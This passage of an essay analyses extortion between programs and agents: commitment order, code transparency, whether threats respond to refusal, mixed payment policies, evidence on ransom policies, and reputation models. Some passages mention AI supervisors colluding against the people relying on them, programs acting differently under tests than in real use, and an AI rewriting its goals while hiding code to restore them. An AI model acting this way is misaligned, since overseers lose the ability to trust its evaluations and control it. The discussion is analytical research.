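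There is also a reason not to read the extortion equilibrium as advice to pay. The test for equilibrium changes one player's program and holds the other's fixed, which is how Carl, the CDT agent, reasons. It leaves out the possibility that a target whose program refused to pay would have faced a different threatener, which Fiona, the FDT agent, would consider.

### The best threat

The order in which players commit can determine who gets the better outcome. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies players who commit one after another. It calls a set of commitments an extortion if each player's commitment is the best available, given the commitments of earlier players.

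In one of their games, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. The payoffs below list Row first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Column wants Row to choose bottom so that Column can choose left and get 3. Committing to left won't achieve this, because Row would then choose top. But Column can commit to choosing right if Row chooses top and left if Row chooses bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it chooses bottom. If Row chose top anyway, Column would prefer to choose left, so the threat works only if Column really is bound by its commitment.

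Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best commitment of this kind in any two-player game. The player who commits first picks its favorite outcome and promises to do its part. It threatens to answer any other action by the second player with the response that hurts the second player most. If the second player would still prefer one of those other actions, the first player tries its next favorite outcome.

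In the worked example, the threatener's favorite outcome is that the target pays and goes unpunished, and its most harmful response to a refusal is to punish. The target prefers paying (−4) to being punished for refusing (−10), so the procedure stops there and returns a rule to leave the target alone if it pays and punish it if it refuses. If the target commits first, its favorite outcome is to refuse and go unpunished, and refusing is also the response that hurts a punisher most. The target therefore commits to refusing in every case, and the threatener is better off leaving it alone.

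In this example, whoever commits first gets its favorite outcome. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in two-player games, going first never hurts a player who can make such conditional commitments. With three players, going first can hurt. They assume an order without modeling how the players arrive at it.

### When the code is only partly visible

Most real agents will see much less of each other than full source code. They may only be able to send each other queries, or know that they belong to the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues represent this limited knowledge by giving each program beliefs about the other, which may be more or less precise.

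They prove that transparency makes no difference if both players have "undetectable deviations", meaning that each could change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. The pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as those of the original game. This rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It also rules out extortion in the worked example, because a target whose refusal would go unnoticed always gains by refusing. This protection holds only when both sides act at once, since a threatener that waits to see whether the money arrives will notice a refusal without reading the target's program.

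Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency programs need to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They defined transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removed. They used eight programs and varied how confident a program had to be that it was facing a suitable partner before it would cooperate. When signals were based on how programs behave and the required confidence was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be certain, cooperation required full transparency.

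They worry that AI systems meant to supervise each other might cooperate against the people relying on them. The experiments didn't include extortion, so it's unclear whether making agents easier to read would make extortion appear as suddenly as cooperation did.

### What the code leaves out

The procedure for finding the best threat compares outcomes, but the two-line rule it produces contains none of the comparisons. The warehouse guard's garbled habit could produce the same rule, so comparing texts, searching for proofs or running simulations wouldn't show which of the two it came from.

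The more robust methods can even discard clues. Cooper and colleagues count it as an advantage that simulation treats two programs alike if they act alike, so stray spaces and reordered instructions don't disrupt cooperation. But a simulation would also miss leftover warehouse code that never affects a negotiation, from which the target could learn a good deal about where the rule came from.

The target can find out how the threatener's program would respond to refusal by running it against a simulated refuser. But the target can't learn from the program whether its designer would have written a different one if he had expected targets to refuse.

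It therefore matters how much of the threatener's behavior the code covers. Some programs may include the step that decides whom to threaten. The target can then run the program on a known refuser and see whether it still makes the demand. If it doesn't, the threat is responsive, and the target can learn this without knowing the program's origin. Other programs start only after an owner picks a target and switches them on. They punish everyone who refuses, and their code doesn't show whether the owner would have threatened a known refuser.

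Simulation can also fail to show who started a conflict. In a three-player example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 wants to punish whichever of the others defects first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first, or it may be punishing a defection it saw when it simulated player 3.

### Evidence about origin

The target has to look beyond the rule to find out why it exists. Each kind of evidence can mislead, even if nobody has tampered with it.

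Training records are the most direct evidence. If the guard's records showed that its developer rewarded it for striking at people who took goods and never trained it to negotiate, that would be strong evidence of an accident. But records may be lost or incomplete, and they may not show why the policy is still in use. An owner might keep an accidental habit because it brings in money, for instance. And if an agent learned in training to extort adaptable partners, its records would contain no decision to extort anyone, even though its threats developed because they worked.

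A second clue is whether the designer had anything to gain. In the worked example, a designer who had good reason to expect fewer than one target in five to pay probably didn't install the rule for profit, though he may have miscalculated. Finding a motive is weaker evidence of a strategic origin, because accidental rules can be profitable too. Suppose the target initially thinks both origins are equally likely. If 90% of deliberate extortionists operate where enough targets pay to make the rule profitable, and 60% of the owners of accidental rules do as well, learning that enough targets pay raises the probability of a strategic origin only from 50% to 60%.

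The target could also check whether the threatener's program models the target's behavior, for example with a module that predicts whether targets will pay. If the threatener uses these predictions to decide whom to threaten, its threats are probably responsive. But a designer can do this modeling before writing the program, which would then contain no trace of it. Finding such a module isn't conclusive either, because a guard might have learned to predict thieves but never use the predictions in a negotiation.

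It can be hard to tell whether a program uses a model it contains. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide for every program whether its output depends on some part of its input. Cooper and colleagues face this problem when determining whether a program's action depends on its private random numbers, so they check instead whether the program accesses those numbers at all. A target could similarly check whether the threatener's code ever runs its model of the target, but this would also flag a program that runs the model but doesn't use its output. In a neural network, even finding the model may be difficult, though Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on the internal workings of such networks will help.

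The most informative test for the target is how the program treats known refusers, though this shows whether the program responds to refusal, not whether its policy is strategic or accidental. PrudentBot's check works this way. But if the target can only send test cases and watch the responses, the threatener's program may behave differently in a real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues note that such tests deter bad behavior only if the program can't distinguish them from real use, and they compare this to the problem of AI systems that recognize evaluations.

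A proof about the threatener's behavior would cover cases that the target hasn't tested, but it may be too long to find. For example, a threatener might make a demand only if it can prove, within some length limit, that the target will pay. To show that the threatener would make no demand of a target that refuses to pay, the target has to prove that the threatener's search would fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than the limit on the search.

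Their argument uses a program that searches, up to a length limit, for a proof that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, so it defects. But no proof within the same limit can show that the search fails, because that proof would also show that the program defects, and the search would have found it. In the version with no length limits, Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by giving PrudentBot stronger axioms for its second check. With a length limit, the only option is a longer search, and nobody knows in general how much longer it needs to be.

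*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for studying ways of bargaining between AIs that would leave every party better off. Existing results assume that agents can verify exactly how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. Without this verification, an agent that offers to make conflict less destructive may worry that the other side will use the offer to bargain harder. One open question is whether agents could rely on a less precise check, such as whether the other side has changed its goals in a particular way.

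Another condition DiGiovanni considers is closer to the question of origin. It requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part in the scheme. A program's responses don't show whether the agent meets this condition, because the condition concerns which program the agent would have chosen with different beliefs. DiGiovanni isn't yet sure how to define the condition precisely or whether it is necessary.

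The agenda suggests that advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment. A target that did this could treat the designer and the guard differently even if their programs were identical. But it would need a trustworthy record of what the designer believed when he wrote the rule, as well as the rule itself.

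## What should the target do when either origin is possible?

A target will seldom have such a record, but it may still be able to estimate how many of the threats it could face are responsive and how many would come anyway. These two estimates are enough to choose between a policy of paying and one of refusing.

### One policy for both kinds of threat

Suppose that in each encounter the target has a chance *q* of receiving an unresponsive threat, whatever its policy is. If its policy is to pay, it also has a chance *s* of receiving a responsive threat. Threateners can see the policy, but the target can't tell which kind of threat it has received. Its average loss per encounter is then

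*d*(*q* + *s*) if it pays, and *hq* if it refuses.

Refusing is the better policy when *q*/(*q* + *s*), the share of a payer's threats that would have come anyway, is less than *d*/*h*. In the worked example *d*/*h* is 4/10, so the target should refuse if this share is below 40%.

Suppose *q* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.05. A payer loses 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 units per encounter and a refuser loses 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so refusing is better. If *q* rises to 0.05 and *s* stays the same, a payer loses 0.40 and a refuser 0.50, so paying is better.

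The origin of a threat matters only because it affects this share. Suppose nine in ten accidental threats are unresponsive, but only two in ten strategic threats are. Refusing is then better if accidents make up less than about 29% of the threats a payer receives. But if half of strategic threats were unresponsive, because many designers can't tell their targets apart, paying would be better even if there were no accidents.

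The size of the demand can matter just as much. If the threateners asked for 1 unit instead of 4, the threshold would fall from 40% to 10%. With *q* at 0.01 and *s* at 0.05, one in six threats against a payer is unresponsive, so the target should now pay, losing 0.06 per encounter instead of 0.10. In Baumann's example, Alice asks Bob for a tenth of what she could destroy. Refusing is the better policy for Bob only if more than nine in ten such demands depend on his willingness to pay.

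A target that has always refused can't estimate the share from its own experience. Over 1,000 encounters at the lower value of *q*, a payer would receive about 60 threats, 10 of them unresponsive. A refuser would receive only those 10. If the refuser assumed that all threats were like these, it would conclude that refusing prevents nothing. It needs to know how many threats similar targets receive when they pay.

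### The refuser's trap

A known refuser can make a similar mistake when deciding about a single threat. Since it receives only unresponsive threats, it can infer that its policy did nothing to prevent this one, and that paying would save it 6 units. But a target that would act on this inference isn't a refuser. Anyone who reads its code or simulates it will find that it pays whenever it is threatened, so it will also receive responsive threats. Its average loss rises from 0.10 to 0.24, and its inference that the threat must be unresponsive is wrong five times out of six.

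Ideally, the target would pay unresponsive threats and refuse the rest, losing only 0.04 per encounter. To tell them apart, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own policy, such as the threatener's training records. A reliable test would reduce a refuser's loss by 0.06 per encounter. With *q* and *s* both at 0.05, it would reduce a payer's loss by 0.20.

A CDT target pays in both cases, because the threat has already arrived and it loses less by paying than by being punished. If it could bind itself beforehand, it would commit to refusing when *q* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.05, except against anyone who had already copied its code, as in retro blackmail.

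An FDT target considers how many threats each policy would bring, so it refuses when *q* is 0.01 and pays when *q* is 0.05. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fiona will sometimes refuse when she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her. They think she wouldn't want to switch to CDT just while she is holding the letter, because a procedure that switched would pay, and blackmailers would threaten it more often.

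UDT gives the same answers when the target knows the rates, but when the target is unsure of them, UDT can differ from a theory that updates on the threat. Suppose there will be only one encounter, and the target thinks the two cases above are equally likely. Averaged over both, the target loses 0.32 if it pays and 0.30 if it refuses, so UDT recommends refusing. But a threat is more likely to arrive if accidents are common, so an agent that updated on the threat before comparing policies would favor paying. Threateners who foresaw this would threaten it, and it would lose 0.32 on average instead of 0.30.

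Even so, when *q* is 0.01, a refuser loses 10 units in one of every hundred encounters, and each time it could have lost only 4. Parfit's objection to refusing over the coconut therefore still applies.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

The blackmailer in the mechanical blackmail problem is never wrong, but Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If Fiona's policy is to pay, she always gets a letter and loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, she loses $1,000,000 each time the blackmailer makes this mistake. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average, so she still refuses.

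The two policies cost the same when the error rate is 0.1%, or one in a thousand, which is also the ratio of the demand to the harm. Above this rate, FDT tells Fiona to pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110.)

Few predictors of human behavior are likely to be this accurate. Soares and Fallenstein stress that even imperfect predictions can matter, giving the example of programmers who predict with 90% accuracy what their AI system will do. If a blackmailer misjudged one refuser in ten, refusing would cost Fiona $100,000 on average, so she would pay. In the worked example, a refuser would still do better than a payer against a threatener this inaccurate, because the demand is much larger relative to the harm.

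However, an inaccurate blackmailer's errors also cost her money. Suppose she recognizes every payer but also writes to 1% of refusers. She gains $1,000 from each payer and loses $1,000,000 on each refuser she writes to, so she makes a profit only if payers outnumber refusers by more than ten to one. If more than one victim in eleven reasoned as Fiona does and refused, blackmail would stop being profitable. FDT could then recommend refusing despite the errors, if the blackmailer would notice the losses and give up.

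### Paying some of the time

So far the target has either always paid or always refused. It could also pay with a probability low enough that threatening it isn't worthwhile. This idea comes from a rule Yudkowsky proposed for the ultimatum game.

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better by offering an even split. The responder averages about $3.33, whereas someone who rejected every unfair offer would get nothing. An offer of $1 leaves the proposer with $9, so the responder accepts it with probability just under 5/9.

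A reader of Samin's advice about threats suggested a simpler rule: accept an offer with a probability equal to the share of the money offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but more deals fail. Yudkowsky's rule accepts an offer of $4 out of $10 about 83% of the time, compared with 40% under the simpler rule.

Samin extended Yudkowsky's rule to threats. In his version of the chicken game, each player gets 2 in the fair outcome and loses 100 in a crash, and a player who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves. He recommends swerving 97% of the time against a player who refuses to. That player then averages 1.85, less than the fair outcome gives, and the two crash only 3% of the time.

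A threatener's average gain from a target that pays with probability *p* is *dp* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is negative if *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *d*), or 1/5 in the worked example. A target that pays slightly less than one time in five therefore gives threateners no reason to threaten it. It still receives unresponsive threats, but it loses an average of about 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 units on each, instead of the 10 it would lose by never paying.

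| Chance of each kind of threat | Always pay | Always refuse | Pay just under 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.01, *s* = 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.088 |
| *q* = 0.03, *s* = 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.264 |
| *q* = 0.05, *s* = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In this model, paying at random always beats refusing, and it beats paying every time if less than about 45% of the threats a payer faces are unresponsive. In the middle row, it is the best of the three policies. The target doesn't need to know the origin of the threat it faces, because the right probability of paying depends only on the demand and the cost of punishing.

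The benefit is small here because punishing costs the threatener little. In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, publishing costs the blackmailer as much as it costs the victim, so Fiona could pay almost 99.9% of the time and still make blackmail unprofitable. Her average loss from a mistaken letter would fall from $1,000,000 to about $2,000. She could tolerate an error rate of almost 50%, compared with 0.1% if she always refused.

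But the target has to know the threatener's payoffs. If punishing actually costs the threatener 0.5 instead of 1, a target that pays almost one time in five becomes worth threatening. It then faces strategic threats as well as accidental ones, and still suffers most of the punishments. In the middle row, its loss would rise from 0.264 to about 0.62, more than twice what it would lose by always paying or always refusing. Samin advises refusing if the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, and otherwise choosing a probability of paying that is low enough to be safe.

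The threatener also has to be able to see the policy. It could read the probability in the target's code, but it would learn almost nothing from one encounter. The target can't make a new random choice each time the threatener repeats the demand, because asking twice would raise the chance of payment from 20% to 36%. Samin's readers noticed the same weakness in the ultimatum game, where a proposer who could demand $9 and fall back on an even split if the responder refused would average more than $7.

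### Threateners who cannot recognize refusers

Many threateners can't see a target's policy. In *Blackmail, continued*, Armstrong describes how this can go wrong, using the example of American prosecutors who threaten defendants with a long list of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally have to try someone who refuses the deal and seek an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never accept such a deal is still at risk, and prosecutors may make an example of him to frighten others.

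If all defendants followed UDT, they would all refuse, and prosecutors would have no reason to make the threat. But most people don't follow UDT, and prosecutors can't tell who does. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must apparently give in to blackmail sometimes. One of his readers imagined 10 UDT agents among 1,000 who follow CDT. With the payoffs of the worked example, a threatener would collect 4,000 units from the payers and lose 10 punishing the refusers. Each refuser would lose 10 units without deterring the threatener, so the refusers would do better to pay. The threatener would start losing money only if more than 80% of all targets refused, the same threshold as under natural selection.

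Other readers hoped that UDT agents could protect themselves by making their policy visible. This is difficult because the payers also see how refusers are treated. If a prosecutor spares a recognized refuser, other defendants may conclude that refusing works for anyone. The prosecutor can safely spare him only if the other defendants understand that he was an exception and that they couldn't pass for one.

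Another reader doubted that signals would make any difference, since a typical prosecutor follows a short script of threatening everyone and punishing whoever refuses. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script because it works, or because their superiors reward them for results. One reader estimated that plea bargains settle 90% or more of cases, so the courts couldn't cope if most defendants refused, though a small minority refusing would hardly affect them.

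Readers also suggested that targets could coordinate, for example by compensating whoever would lose the least by refusing. A doctor in Finland wrote that patients' relatives sometimes threatened him with complaints or bad press if he didn't give them what they wanted. He had always refused, and the worst that had followed was some badmouthing. He thought such threats were more effective in the United States, where enough cases had gone badly for doctors. If he is right, the same refusal may bring a doctor more harm in one country than in another because of how other doctors there usually respond.

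### The mix of threateners

The target's best response also depends on which other threateners it might meet. Soares illustrates the general point with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent defects against the rock, since the rock will cooperate anyway. But if only one opponent in ten is a rock, and the other nine cooperate only with players who would cooperate with a rock, the agent should cooperate with the rock too.

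The same is true of the warehouse guard. If it were the only threatener, the target should pay it. But suppose it is one of 100 threateners that look alike, of which 10 are accidents and 90 would leave a refuser alone. A target that always pays loses 400 units, while one that always refuses loses 100, so the target should refuse the guard as well. If 50 of the 100 were accidents, always refusing would lose 500 units and always paying would still lose 400, so paying would be better.

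Soares thinks an agent should weight the opponents it expects by the resources they control instead of counting them equally. Targets should similarly weight threats by size when the sizes differ. In the worked example, a target that refuses loses 6 extra units for each unresponsive threat and saves the amount of the demand for each responsive one. One extortionist who would demand 100 units from a target that pays therefore outweighs 16 accidental threats of the usual size.

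### Does refusing ransoms reduce kidnapping?

The experience of governments that refuse to pay ransoms for hostages gives some idea of how responsive real threats are. The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists since 1973, when gunmen in Khartoum murdered two American diplomats hours after President Nixon publicly rejected their demands.

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) suggests several reasons why kidnappers might take Americans despite the policy. They may not know about it or may not believe it, especially since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Or they may not care, because they want publicity, a concession from another government, or money from the victim's family or employer. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016.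 The kidnappers in 118 of these cases are unidentified, but Jenkins thinks most were criminal gangs that would accept a ransom from anyone.

The best evidence that refusing works comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They used a statistical model to detect changes in the rate of kidnappings over time, and compared countries grouped by how often they make concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

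Even these figures suggest that many kidnappings are unresponsive. If paying raises the number of kidnappings by 64% to 87%, then between 53% and 61% of the kidnappings a paying government faces would have happened anyway. By the *d*/*h* rule, a government should then refuse only if it considers paying a ransom more than half as bad as what happens to a hostage when it refuses. This calculation is rough, partly because the countries in the study differed less in practice than in their official policies. Jenkins reports that kidnappers of Americans won concessions in 10.7% of cases between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8% for ten countries that reportedly pay. The difference in kidnappings between always paying and never paying could therefore be larger.

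Other researchers have found no deterrent effect. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. The United States and Britain refuse to pay, while France and Italy reportedly pay, so these figures show no clear link between policy and risk. But the figures aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were in dangerous places. Jenkins also notes that kidnappers often seize whoever is available and may not know a victim's nationality beforehand.

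Refusing to pay ransom seems to have a clearer effect on what happens to hostages than on how many are taken. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Policy may not be the only reason, since these groups were also especially hostile to the United States. A West Point study that Jenkins reviews found that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6% of theirs. Some of the other kidnappers wanted money and got it from private payers.

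One country's refusal to pay can also lead kidnappers to abuse its hostages to put more pressure on the governments that do pay, much as in Armstrong's example. The security researcher Tom Keatinge describes this tactic in King's College London's *Uncoordinated international ban on terrorist kidnap for ransom demands* (2017). His colleague Anja Shortland says that partial bans also lead kidnappers to expect and demand larger ransoms.

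Refusal sometimes moves the threat to someone else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, its officials may have become safer, but guerrillas turned to companies and their executives, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins describes this as diversion instead of deterrence.

Italy tried to stop families from paying ransoms with a March 1991 law that allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnapped people and their close relatives. But Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, show that most of the decline in kidnappings came earlier. Kidnappers in Italy took about 46 people a year between 1974 and 1984, and about ten a year over the next decade. Barbieri and Mete treat the law as one of several influences, along with the growing drug trade, pressure on politicians and the behavior of the police.

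One of their cases also shows that paying doesn't always end a threat. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988, and that August his family paid a billion lire. The kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. Casella escaped in January 1990. In the worked example, if payment failed to prevent the harm one time in four, a payer would lose an average of 6.5 units per threat instead of 4. The target should then refuse as long as less than 65% of the threats a payer faces were unresponsive.

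Ransoms may also harm people who had no part in the negotiations. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarizes a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga of two jihadist groups in West Africa. The number or severity of one group's attacks rose in the 90 days after two ransom payments to it. Two payments are too few to support a general conclusion, and the researchers measured attacks, not kidnappings. But if the effect is real, paying does harm beyond the loss of the ransom money, which strengthens the case for refusing.

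Jenkins found that the strongest influence on kidnapping was whether the authorities caught the kidnappers and broke up their gangs. Americans routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, yet kidnapping is uncommon in the United States because kidnappers are likely to go to prison. Arresting a gang can stop kidnappings that no policy of refusing to pay would have prevented.

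## Can a strategic threatener pass as an accidental one?

If a target could recognize accidental threats, the ones that would have come anyway, it would do best to give in to those and refuse the rest. But once others know it does this, strategic threateners have a reason to look accidental. Wei Dai raised this problem in his exchange with Samin about boulders. He added that agents might also gain by never modeling other people in detail, since they could then truthfully say they hadn't predicted how anyone would respond.

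An extortionist could easily imitate the warehouse guard by training a system in a real warehouse, rewarding it for striking at anyone who took goods, and then using it in negotiations as if by mistake. The code and training records would match those of a genuine accident.

### Boulders that somebody made

Samin answered that a boulder made to influence others is still a threat, and another participant said the same of a company's powerless representative. That participant also considered an agent that wants only to make the target pay and permanently disables itself to achieve this. This leaves nobody who obviously benefits, so he thought the agent must be either somebody's tool or a hostile piece of nature.

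A threatener could also change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss an advanced AI that rewrites its utility function, which specifies its goals, in order to bargain better. It could make itself want revenge even when revenge sets back its other goals, and show its opponents that it had done so. It would then prefer to punish anyone who refused its demands, so by Parfit's definition it would be giving a warning. Samin would still call this a threat if the AI had changed its preferences to influence others.

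These replies help only a target that knows the threat's history. Even knowing that people sent a boulder isn't enough, because quarry workers who stack stone carelessly also send boulders onto the road, without meaning to influence anyone. With the rewritten AI, the target would need to know what the AI wanted before the rewrite.

An AI would gain more by pretending to change than by actually changing, so Miller and colleagues expect others to look for evidence that is hard to fake. The AI might even hide a virus near its code to restore its old goals later. A target that can read all of a threatener's code can tell whether it is really willing to punish, but the threatener can still lie about where that willingness came from. One participant in the boulder discussion accepted that smarter agents could probably fool a target about this, but thought it was no special problem for FDT or UDT.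 Even if that is right, a target that gives in only to accidental threateners still has to distinguish them from strategic ones.

### When a disguise pays

Suppose a target pays whatever looks like an accident and refuses whatever looks like a scheme. A schemer can disguise its threat at a cost *k*, and the disguise works with probability *m*. If it works, the schemer collects the demand. If it fails, the target refuses and the schemer's rule makes it punish. Its average gain is

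*md* − (1 − *m*)*c* − *k*,

which comes to 5*m* − 1 − *k* in the worked example. A disguise that works half the time therefore pays if it costs less than 1.5 units. A free one pays if it works more than one time in five.

A disguise also takes fewer resources per target when it is used on more targets. If training a fake warehouse guard takes 500 units and its owner sends it to 1,000 targets, that is half a unit per target, and the disguise needs to work only slightly more than 30% of the time. A schemer that can drop the demand when the target sees through the disguise does better still. It never has to punish, so a disguise that takes no resources is worth using however rarely it works.

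The larger the demand, the smaller the share of targets the schemer also has to fool to make a profit. If the disguise is free, it has to fool more than half of its targets when it demands 1 unit, but only slightly more than one in ten when it demands 9. A target can therefore be more trusting about small demands than about large ones.

### How good the test has to be

The target's test can mistake a strategic threatener for an accidental one, or an accidental threatener for a strategic one. Suppose again that in each encounter the target has a 0.01 chance of meeting an accidental threatener and a 0.05 chance of meeting a strategic one that will threaten it if doing so is profitable. Suppose also that strategic threateners lose nothing by disguising themselves as accidental, and that the test classifies one in ten accidental threateners as strategic.

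| Policy | Average loss per encounter |
|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.10 |
| Always pay | 0.24 |
| Pay apparent accidents, test misses 10% of schemes | 0.046 |
| Pay apparent accidents, test misses 25% of schemes | 0.471 |
| Pay apparent accidents, test misses 50% of schemes | 0.396 |

If the test misses only 10% of schemes, a schemer would lose half a unit on average, so it makes no threat and the target faces only real accidents. If the test misses 25%, a schemer gains a quarter of a unit on average and makes the threat. The target then refuses three schemes out of four and loses 10 units each time. Even though the test catches most schemes, the target loses almost twice as much as it would by paying everyone.

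A policy of paying only threateners who appear accidental therefore needs a test that catches more than four in five strategic ones, unless disguise greatly reduces their payoff. If passing the test reduces a strategic threatener's payoff by 4 units or more, the threat isn't worth making even with a perfect disguise.

The test also has to work against schemers who practice. Suppose each new disguise has a 10% chance of passing. A schemer who can read the target's code can run the test privately, and has a 65% chance of finding a disguise that passes within ten independent attempts. If it finds one, it can use that disguise every time, and the target will pay. Evidence that takes substantial resources to produce is therefore safer than a checklist that anyone can rehearse.

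Even a poor test is of some use if the target randomizes whether it pays. If the test misses half of all schemes, the target can pay apparent accidents just under 40% of the time and never pay apparent schemes. A schemer then has just under a one in five chance of being paid, so threatening isn't worthwhile. The target loses about 0.078 per encounter, slightly less than the 0.088 it would lose by paying just under one threat in five without a test. Samin suggested something similar for a world where some agents can turn into animals. People who couldn't tell why an animal was charging at them could sometimes put it to sleep with a gun instead of running away.

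### Imitating someone who is bound to punish

If the target can't read a strategic threatener's code, the threatener first has to convince it that the threat is real. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyzes a threatener who can't bind himself to carry out a threat or to refrain once he has been paid. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, he gets no money. If carrying it out would benefit him, a single payment won't stop him, so in a game of fixed length the victim pays nothing and suffers the harm. The victim can buy safety only in an endless game, with a stream of payments that the threatener doesn't want to lose. A strategic threatener would therefore like to seem bound to punish targets who refuse, but not likely to punish those who pay.

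Economists studied this kind of imitation in the 1980s, using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. Local rivals decide one after another whether to enter its markets, and the store can fight each of them with a price war that costs more than sharing the market. In the last town, it has no later rival to deter, so it won't fight. Rivals know this, so fighting in the second-to-last town wouldn't deter anyone either. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights.

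Two papers showed that a little doubt about the store changes this result. If rivals think the store might be the kind that always fights, an ordinary store can gain by fighting early to keep later rivals out. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation and Reputation* (1982) responded to the view that price wars cost the predator too much and seldom drive out rivals.

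The same reasoning applies to the worked example. One threatener meets 100 targets in turn, and each target knows what happened to those before it. There is a 1% chance that the threatener is committed, meaning it punishes every refusal. Otherwise it is ordinary, and it punishes only if that will earn it more later. A target refuses if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 40%, because it would lose 4 units by paying and 10 by being punished.

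Suppose that two targets remain and, for now, that there is a 10% chance the threatener is committed. An ordinary threatener would accept losing 1 unit to punish a refusal if this made the last target pay 4. But if it always punished, the last target would learn nothing from the punishment and would still refuse. In equilibrium, an ordinary threatener punishes one time in six. After seeing a punishment, the last target puts the chance of commitment at exactly 40% and pays one time in four, so the threatener's expected gain equals the 1 unit it loses by punishing. The earlier target therefore faces a 25% chance of punishment, although only 10% of threateners are committed.

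That target would pay if the initial chance of commitment were above 16%, which is 0.4 squared. With *n* targets left, the threshold is 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>. With six left, it is about 0.4%, so a 1% chance of commitment makes the first 95 of the 100 targets pay. An ordinary threatener collects 380 units from them without punishing anyone. Making committed threateners ten times rarer would hardly help, because the first 93 targets would still pay.

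All this assumes that each target decides as Carl would, taking the other targets' choices as fixed. If all 100 were known to refuse whatever happened, an ordinary threatener would gain nothing by building a reputation. Only a committed one would punish, and each target would lose an average of 0.1 units instead of 4. But a single target that refused early on would just be punished.

### Obstinate bargainers

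Targets can also pretend to be more stubborn than they are. *Reputational Bargaining*, an economics paper, describes an earlier model by Roger Myerson in which only one of two bargainers has a small chance of being someone who always insists on a certain share. If both are patient, that bargainer gets roughly that share, even if waiting hurts him more than it hurts the other.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, allowed for obstinate types on both sides. Levin (2006), in lecture notes of the same title, compares their model to a war of attrition. Each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first, and an ordinary player who gives in can no longer pass as obstinate. Abreu and Gul find that as real obstinacy becomes very rare, delays disappear and the more patient side gets more. If one player's rate of impatience is 5% and the other's is 10%, the first gets about $6.67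 of $10 and the second about $3.33, provided both could imitate many obstinate types.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, added obstinate bargainers to a laboratory version of the Abreu and Gul model and found that subjects imitated them. In the model in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, a negotiator can threaten to walk out by imitating someone who is bound to do so, which shifts bargaining power to whoever can influence the deadline.

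### How much madness is enough?

How convincing an imitation has to be depends on the target's critical risk, which is Ellsberg's term for the chance of punishment above which the target would rather give in. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) describes the coercer's problem as getting the target's perceived risk above its critical risk, either by raising the perceived risk or by lowering the critical risk.

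For a target that considers only the threat in front of it, the critical risk is *d*/*h*, or 40% in the worked example. The same ratio was the threshold for choosing a policy, but there it applied to the share of threats that would have come anyway. In mechanical blackmail the critical risk is only 0.1%. In a 1959 lecture on the political uses of madness, Ellsberg described a blackmailer whom others believe to be "at least 1% likely to do anything". That reputation would be more than enough against Carl, but would achieve very little against the target in the worked example.

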